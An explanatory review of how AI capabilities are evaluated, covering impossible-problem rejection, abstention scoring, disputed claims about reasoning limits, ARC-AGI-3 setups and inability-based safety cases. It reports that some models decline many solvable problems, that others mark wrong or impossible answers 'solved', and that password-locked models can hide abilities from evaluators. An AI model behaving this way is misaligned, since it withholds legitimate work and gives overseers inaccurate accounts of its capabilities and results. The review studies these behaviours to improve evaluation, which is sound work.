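Yang and Wang used a text-matching program to sort the 74 answers in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted an impossible problem from the main set. No human checked the sorting. Twenty-seven answers, all from the two Opus models, either stated the violation or contained a limit below the stated load or speed. Another 29 matched a changed problem, such as one with a stronger beam, and 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit. In a larger sample, a second model classified all 38 replies in the clearest category as stating the violation, but the limits it quoted from them met the numerical criterion in only 32 (84%), just below the 85% that Yang and Wang had required in advance.

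### Asking only whether the design is possible

To test whether these models could recognise an impossible design at all, Yang and Wang made 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible. In one version of the test, they replaced all the questions with one: can the beam carry this load without collapsing, or can the disk reach this speed without bursting?

Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beam designs, rejected all 20. Neither model rejected a possible design. When Yang and Wang asked for full answers to the same problems, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs and Gemini accepted 6 of the 20. In 10 of the 21 replies that accepted an impossible design, Opus 5 also stated the violation.

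The difference was largest close to the limit. Opus 5 rejected none of the ten beams that were 0.03% or 0.1% past the collapse limit when it gave full answers, but it rejected all ten when asked only about feasibility. It also accepted every valid beam the same distance below the limit.

By the definition of capability used here, Opus 5 can recognise impossible beams and disks of these kinds, because it does so almost perfectly when given a reasonable prompt. An evaluator who had only the full answers could easily have concluded that it cannot. The feasibility question is a separate task, so it does not show what either model noticed while writing its full answers.

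Yang and Wang let Opus 5 run Python on the main problems, but its rejection rate did not change detectably. For 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted, its code had printed a limit below the stated value.

### Why rejections need solvable controls

GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set, and Fable 5.1 rejected 15. But Luna also rejected 18 of the 38 valid problems, while Fable 5.1 rejected none. Most of Luna's apparent skill at spotting impossible beams could therefore come from a tendency to reject problems whether or not they have a solution.

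In every version that asked for full answers, Luna declined 10 to 13 of the 20 valid new disks. It did so even when a reference sheet gave the correct burst speed and stated that the test speed was below it. Its reasons included the difficulty of the problem and wrong values for the limit. Its rejections in these versions were nearly useless as a sign that a disk was impossible. When asked only about feasibility, Luna rejected 14 of the 20 impossible disks and none of the valid ones, so those rejections were reliable.

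The same problem can arise when a prompt encourages models to look for flaws. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt said a problem might be unsolvable, two models adapted to a particular language rejected more unsolvable problems in that language, but they also wrongly rejected far more solvable ones. In Yang and Wang's earlier study, four models could label a problem "flawed" if they explained the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones.

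### The effect of wording and answer format

The ordinary prompt told the model to report "cannot solve" if it "cannot give a valid answer". A model might read this as permission to report "solved" when three of its four answers are valid. Yang and Wang tested two changes on the main beams, running all three versions at the same time with Opus 5:

- With the ordinary instruction, it rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams.
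- With an instruction to decline if any requested quantity has no valid value, it rejected 10.
- With a separate status for each answer, it rejected 14.

None of the versions caused a false alarm. Rewording produced a statistically significant improvement, but the further improvement from separate statuses was not significant. In each of its 14 rejections with separate statuses, Opus 5 declined only the fourth question and answered the other three correctly.

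On 20 new impossible beam problems, Opus 5 rejected 14 when the impossible question was the only one and 18 when three answerable questions came with it. The obvious explanation is that a model has to give the whole problem one status, so it must choose between discarding three good answers and keeping a bad one. That would make rejections rarer as the number of good answers increases, but here they became more common.

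Separate statuses also did not help consistently on new problems. With them, Opus 5 rejected four more beams but fewer disks, and Gemini's results on beams did not change. Adding a reference sheet with the limit raised rejections to 79 or 80 out of 80 in both formats. But the sheet also stated whether the load or speed was "above" or "below" the limit, so a model could succeed by following that word.

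### An assumption missing from the beam problems

The beams in the main set have a different cross-section on each side of the middle support. Standard theory uses the weaker section to calculate when the beam yields at that support, but the problem statement did not include this rule. In one example, the weaker section gives a collapse factor of 2.251 and the stronger one gives 2.307. The stated factor was 2.273, so whether the problem has a solution depends on which section is used.

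Opus 5's reply on this beam could defensibly be marked "solved". It used the stronger section, found a moment of −167.3 kilonewton-metres at the support under full load, added the 154.4 recovered on unloading, and answered −12.9. It also noted that with the weaker section, the beam would collapse before reaching the stated load.

This ambiguity affects 14 of the 20 impossible beams. The other six are impossible under either reading, and Opus 5 rejected only one of them. Yang and Wang also reran the main beams in two versions, one with the original wording and one with the rule written out and the data declared exact. Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 clarified beams and none of the originals. For 13 of the 15 clarified beams it accepted, its reply included a statement that the load was impossible. The missing assumption therefore explains some of the failures but not most of them.

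Rounding is a smaller concern. If the stated numbers are rounded measurements, every impossible beam in the main set with a margin of 3% or less could in fact be possible. Fable 5.1 rejected all six beams at 0.1% beyond collapse but none of the six at 0.03%, which may reflect a sensible tolerance rather than a mistake. Beams 10% or 30% beyond collapse stayed impossible in all of Yang and Wang's rounding checks.

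The study is also limited by its small samples and by testing only two kinds of problem. Opus 5 scored 1, 3 and 0 on different days with the same 20 beams and the same ordinary prompt. Gemini's results are harder to interpret than Opus 5's because Gemini often returned no answer, and Yang and Wang counted a missing answer to an impossible problem as a failure to reject the problem.

### False theorems and unanswerable questions

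Benchmarks in other subjects also show that models good at solving problems are not always good at rejecting bad ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which takes statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, makes each one false, and asks a model to prove it. The model succeeds if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot provide a proof.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs.

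In a variant of the test, three models saw the true and false versions of 56 statements and had to judge whether each was true instead of proving it. This resembles Yang and Wang's feasibility question.

| Model | False statements rejected when asked for a proof | False statements rejected when asked for a verdict | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 60.7% | 81.3% |
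| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 41.1% | 52.7% |

All three models rejected far more false statements when asked for a verdict than when asked for a proof. But this is not evidence of hidden ability in Step 3.5 Flash, because its overall accuracy of 47% is no better than guessing. Only Gemini could clearly tell many of the true statements from the false ones, so it is the only model for which there is good evidence that asking for a proof hid an ability to judge. Prompting models to criticise and revise their proofs raised Gemini's score from 14% to 35% and Step's from 7% to 28%, but barely changed GLM's. The models mostly tried to repair the proof instead of questioning the statement.

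The main BrokenArXiv score includes no solvable problems as controls, so a model that answered every request with "I cannot prove this" would score 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on a companion test of research questions, which suggests that it does not decline everything, but those questions ask for a final answer rather than a proof.

SOOHAK, a benchmark from 64 mathematicians, includes 99 problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw, so simply refusing to answer gets no credit. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, no model reached 50%. GLM-5 scored highest, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the Qwen3 models scored below 3%. Larger models and longer reasoning steadily improved scores on solvable problems but not on flawed ones.

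*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. In its tests of 20 models on 20 datasets, model size made little difference to how well they abstained. Training models to reason made them 24% less likely, on average, to abstain when they should, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that reasoning models often internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain.

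All of these scores come from models older than the 12 that Yang and Wang tested. The near-perfect results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol show that a reasoning model can reject impossible problems without false alarms, at least in two areas of mechanics. Newer models still have trouble elsewhere. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data that scientific questions depended on. Opus 5.5 still gave the answer in the key 85% of the time, presumably by drawing on background knowledge or guessing. That rate fell to 37% when the list of options included "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". Opus 5.5 chose this option 59% of the time when the data were missing and never when they were complete. A test without the option would have missed most of the model's ability to detect missing data.

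### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of this behaviour to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. The usual scoring ranks the second model higher, 64 to 60, although it gave 36 wrong answers. If the scoring deducts a point for each wrong answer, the first model wins, 60 to 28.

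More generally, an evaluator can choose a confidence level $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

$$p-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-p)=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

if it answers and zero if it abstains, so answering pays only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The usual scoring corresponds to $t=0$. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few specialised tests of hallucination cannot outweigh hundreds that reward guessing.

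Their paper, a version of which appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also explains why models make such errors before any of this scoring takes place. A model that generates only valid statements must implicitly separate valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues turn any model into a classifier by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and prove that, apart from terms that are usually small,

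$$\text{rate of false outputs}\gtrsim 2\times\text{classification error}.$$

Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify as true or false. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training on text.

Experiments on rewards fit the argument about scoring. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave models some reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

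Yang and Wang tried the idea without training. They added a scoring rule with $t=0.9$ to the prompt, so a wrong answer lost nine points. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of the 18 impossible disks to rejecting all of them, and Opus 5 went from 9 to 18, with no false alarms in either case. Only the first increase was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt also drew attention to the option of declining, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

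Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation. When Opus 5 wrote that a load was impossible and then reported "solved", it apparently wasn't guessing whether the beam would hold. A related incentive may matter more in such cases. If nearly all training problems have answers, a model rarely gains anything by declaring one impossible, however sure it is. This would also fit the decline that Kirichenko and colleagues found after training for reasoning, although their result does not establish the cause.

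### Whether models can predict their own failures

A model that declines a solvable problem is in effect predicting that it would fail. If such predictions were accurate, evaluators could use them as negative examples. Two studies offer some hope that they are. Kadavath and others (2022), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that a model's replies to questions about its own answers carry information about whether those answers are right. Kumaran and others (2026), cited by Yang and Wang, found that a model's abstentions followed its internal confidence.

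In Yang and Wang's tests, eight of the 12 models replied to every problem in the main set and had no false alarms. Together, these eight attempted 304 valid problems and got at least one answer wrong in 16. They reported "solved" for all 16, so they identified none of their own failures, although a report of "solved" was right about 95% of the time.

GPT-6-Luna admitted to difficulty with some problems, but its admissions were of limited use. It declined 18 of the 38 valid problems, and it may have been right that it could not solve many of them. It reported the other 20 as solved but had solved only six.

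Agents that plan a series of actions are even less likely to report that a task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested such agents on tasks that were either solvable or provably unsolvable. They correctly declared a task impossible in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, or 9%. Of these declarations, 22 were made without feedback from the environment, and more than half of those 22 came from one task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. The agents wrongly declared a task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, so 32 of their 33 declarations were right. But without feedback, even the best model produced a successful plan only 61% of the time on average, so most failures came without a declaration that the task was impossible.

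Some models decline far more often than others for reasons that seem to have little to do with what they know. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, whereas ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra had the largest increase, to 74%, but it still chose a wrong answer in the other 26% of cases. A model may abstain when the correct answer is present because it does not know it. Still, an evaluator who assumed that models abstain only on what they do not know, and always do so, would conclude that Terra knows everything on the test and Astra very little.

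A model can also decline problems that it is able to solve. Haiku 5.5 solved 14 of Yang and Wang's 20 valid beams with the ordinary prompt. It declined 16 of the same 20 when the prompt included the nine-point penalty. It therefore declined at least $14+16-20=10$ beams that it had solved with the ordinary prompt.

Haiku may have been following the scoring rule sensibly. A model that solves 70% of such problems and cannot tell which ones it will get right scores an average of $0.7-9\times0.3=-2$ points on each one it answers, so it does better to decline them all. Its refusals would then be poor evidence of what it cannot do. An evaluator can check for this by asking the model to attempt every problem it declines, with no penalty for a wrong answer.

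## Published claims that models cannot do something, and how they fared

Researchers have published many claims about what language models cannot do, and later experiments have tested some of them. So far, a claim can have turned out in one of three ways:

- The same model succeeded under a better test, so the inference from its failures was wrong.
- Only a later model succeeded, so the claim may have been right when its authors made it.
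- No model has succeeded yet, so the limit still stands.

The best-documented cases are famous largely because people disputed them. They show how claims about what models cannot do go wrong, but not how often, since researchers rarely try to replicate a correct claim about an obscure task.

### A different prompt for the same model

BIG-Bench is a collection of about 200 tasks for testing language models. Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, selected some of the hardest, now known as BIG-Bench Hard, and tested Google's PaLM models on them. Without retraining the models, they compared the usual prompt, which contained a few examples with answers, with one that led the models to write out their reasoning.

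One of the tasks, Web of Lies, consists of puzzles like this: Ann tells the truth, Ben says that Ann lies, and Cara says that Ben lies. Does Cara tell the truth? (She does.) With the usual prompt, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, the same as guessing. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from about 45% for the smallest model to about 100% for the largest.

The flat line at 50% wrongly suggested that a bigger model would not help either. Any claim that the largest PaLM could not do the task was also wrong. The smallest PaLM did no better than chance with either prompt, so the new test would not have refuted the same claim about that model. Bowman says such differences are common, and that a model may consistently fail at a task that a model trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale does well.

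### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published a much more widely reported claim. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that reason in writing before they answer, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.
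- In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a line swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. This takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move without using tools, and a program checked the moves. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

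Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles reached around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (255 moves), four checkers of each colour in Checkers Jumping (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). Near those sizes, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable problem-solving abilities, and suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers".

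### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

The main reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Its most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the original study included such puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure, even if it correctly stated that the puzzle had no solution.

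Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes $10\times(2^{12}-1)=40{,}950$ tokens, and one for 13 disks takes 81,910, which exceeds the limit. But a solution for eight disks takes only 2,550. Lawsen accepted that the models failed well before the limit and suggested that they chose to cut their answers short. In another person's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

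Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy firmly.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models made their first wrong moves early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is a good answer to the objection about length, because stopping early would leave a list of moves incomplete but would not put wrong moves in it.

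They also tested whether random sampling caused the failures. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed with eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed with nine disks.

On the program, Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, much as a teacher may want a student to integrate by hand even though software can do it. Writing the program and listing the moves are different tasks. A model that writes the program has the method available in some form, though it may have memorised this textbook example. Writing the program does not show that the model can carry out 255 moves without a mistake.

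### Replications with solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing and ten tries at each size. The model reliably solved River Crossing with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, including on the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

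The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty here. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 99 crossings forward and 98 back, but they all repeat the same simple routine. With a boat for three, five pairs is the largest solvable case, and it has very few solutions.

Apple's experiment did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available at the time. That model's success therefore contradicts the general claim about mid-2025 reasoning models, but does not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 could have solved the same puzzles.

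The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached, so no answer had to be long. Gemini still consistently failed with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

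### Small errors over many moves

A sudden drop in accuracy need not mean that a model's reasoning breaks down at a certain size. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens add up over a long task until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

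$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, and the number of moves as the length, the formula gives these values for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

The noise rate is the same in every row. Accuracy plunges because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

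Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. A good fit does not prove the mechanism, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports the broader point with different experiments. It attributes failures on lengthened versions of simple tasks to mistakes in carrying out the steps, and finds that a model makes more mistakes when the text it is working from contains its earlier mistakes.

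If the problem lies in carrying out many steps, splitting the task up should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used fairly small models that do not reason in writing before answering. A program asked for one move at a time, showed the model only the information needed for that move, discarded answers with suspicious formatting, and repeated the request until one answer had come up $k$ more times than any other.

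If the model gives the right move with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong move, the vote picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives about a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and requiring a four-vote lead gives about a 99% chance.

Voting fails when the model chooses a wrong move more often than the right one. If it chooses the right move with probability $p=0.4$, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in Checkers Jumping. They put the best strategy in the prompt and had models make one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. The hard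 moves differed from model to model, which suggests that they are not inherently hard.

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 20% of runs with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, none with 15 and 96% with 16. An evaluator who stopped at 15 would have put the limit in the wrong place. The model solved all four sizes every time when it had to plan eight moves ahead at the difficult points and the votes came from several overlapping plans. The earlier example of adding numbers assumed that a system that can handle one length can also handle every shorter one, which is not always true of real models.

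Newer models have also succeeded on harder puzzles without this kind of help. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi, where every other model tested failed. All the models failed at the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

The Apple study's Tower of Hanoi measurements are therefore valid for the models and conditions it tested. Its broader conclusion about reasoning does not follow from them, because accumulated small errors could produce the same drop in accuracy. Failures on the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles are not evidence of a limit in the models.

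### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games with no instructions, in March 2026. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no prior knowledge solved all of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the first scores for leading models: 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Grok-4.20.

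These percentages are not shares of games solved. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

A model that finished every level with ten times as many actions as that person would score 1%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

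By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard test setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Newer models and a better setup both contributed to the rise from under 1%.

#### What the standard setup left out

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard setup limited the performance of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons privately before each action, but the setup discarded that reasoning after the action and kept only the moves and brief notes about them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

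OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. With the new settings, it also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

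OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but the change seems fair. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted general settings that are open to every customer but ruled out setups built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His distinction is close to the requirement that a reasonable prompt must not supply the answer.

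In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a setup made by hand for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar one.

#### Newer models or a better setup

The scores of successive OpenAI models give a rough idea of the two effects. The GPT-6 Astra figures are the model's best results with each setup, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
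|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard setup, scores rose by 70 points between March and November, and most of that gain must come from newer models. The comparison is imperfect, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, lower than its score on the public games. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also records a change to the default prompt around the time ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. The new wording explicitly invites models to carry information forward.

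In the table, the better setup raised a given model's score by 25 to 37 points. The gain depends on how much the model reasons. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapted one. At its maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The adapted setup cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the maximum setting, so a larger budget does not explain the gain.

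Rerunning the March models with the better setup would be the best way to find out whether their original scores were misleading. If the two settings had tripled GPT-5.4's score, as they did GPT-5.6 Sol's, it would still have been below 1%. GPT-5.4 might not have improved by the same factor, but the launch result was probably about right for the models of the time. However, anyone who concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% that it could not learn such games was wrong.

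### A claim that still stands

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the claim in its title on a recent test. For two unpublished papers, researchers asked the original authors to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to AI agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. The authors unambiguously rejected both papers that the agents produced.

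A larger budget alone would probably not have helped. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could check the balance and had been told to use it all. They dropped their most ambitious aims on the first day and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A setup that forced them to revisit those early decisions might do better. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

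### What a claim should specify

In Apple's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely or never listed a correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks when it had no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens, judging by 25 analysed answers. Every later experiment described here is compatible with that finding, including Gemini's river crossings, the 15-disk program and the million-move solution. The broader claim that "reasoning models cannot solve complex puzzles" was wrong soon after publication, if not before.

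The second version names a model, a date, a test setup, a budget and a range of tasks. The budget should include the number of tries as well as tokens and money, because 25 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 11%. The range of tasks should list the sizes tested, since GPT-5.2's results with 15 and 16 checkers show that a model can fail at one size and succeed at a larger one. A developer's claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs the same details.

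An undated claim about current models easily becomes a prediction about future ones, and such predictions can quickly become outdated. Bowman describes a summer 2021 competition in which professional forecasters predicted how well language models would do on two tasks over the next four years. The forecasters had access to experts and a cash incentive to be accurate. One year later, models had already done substantially better than the forecasters expected for 2024.

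## Judging that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous

Developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the skill to cause a particular serious harm. This is called an inability argument. It is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers also write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare arguing that a model is safe to explaining why a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument the robber is an infant, while in a control argument the robber is an adult in jail, and the diamond is safe only as long as the jail holds. An inability argument has to hold even if anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards. This requires more than incapacity as defined here, because the argument must also rule out skills that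 the model would show only after further training.

### From a harm to a failed test

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example from computer security. In simplified form, it makes five claims:

1. One harm to rule out is that someone with technical skills but no hacking experience uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure.
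2. To do this, the person would have to find and exploit software vulnerabilities at least as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
3. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system, are a good test of that skill.
4. In these exercises, the model does not bring a non-expert up to the apprentice's level.
5. The evaluators brought out the model's full ability, so the result is not due to poor elicitation.

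The list of harms may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the harms that need the least skill, because a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. This is reasonable, but abilities do not always follow the order of difficulty. GPT-5.2, for example, failed with 15 checkers and succeeded with 16. The list will also lack attack methods that governments keep secret and kinds of attack that nobody has foreseen. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to deal with unforeseen attacks. They acknowledge that this may be too slow, especially for an open model, which its developer cannot take back.

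The exercises may also be harder than the real attack. A failed test is reassuring only if anyone who could carry out the attack could also pass the test. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how apprentices and non-experts score without the model, which requires experiments with people. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure gives evaluators an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

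To rule out hidden abilities, Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the task. Fine-tuning worked on most password-locked models but not against the harder lock. It can also miss an ability if the demonstrations use a different method from the one that would work for the model. A government might also have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities, and could use it to bring out an ability they missed.

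A correct finding that a model can't do a dangerous task may not stay true, because users can connect the model to new tools or find better ways of prompting it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by testing easier versions of the task. A model that fails these is further from danger than one that narrowly fails the full task. The margin has to be larger than any improvement users are likely to find, and such improvements can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, two changes to the test setup nearly tripled a model's score.

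Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false but suggest that probabilities would be more realistic. If each of the five claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be

$$0.95^5\approx77\%.$$

A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so the other 23% is not the probability of a catastrophe. But this argument alone could not show that the probability is below 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable level.

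### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most biology tests for language models consist of questions on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

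The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus often used in gene therapy. Four participants with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was 6.6%, the rate with them could have been anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

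This result is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real benefit. They calculate that the chance of a significant result would have been only about 36% if the models had doubled the odds of success, and 73% if the models had tripled them.

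Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The share of people who reached an intermediate step was also higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

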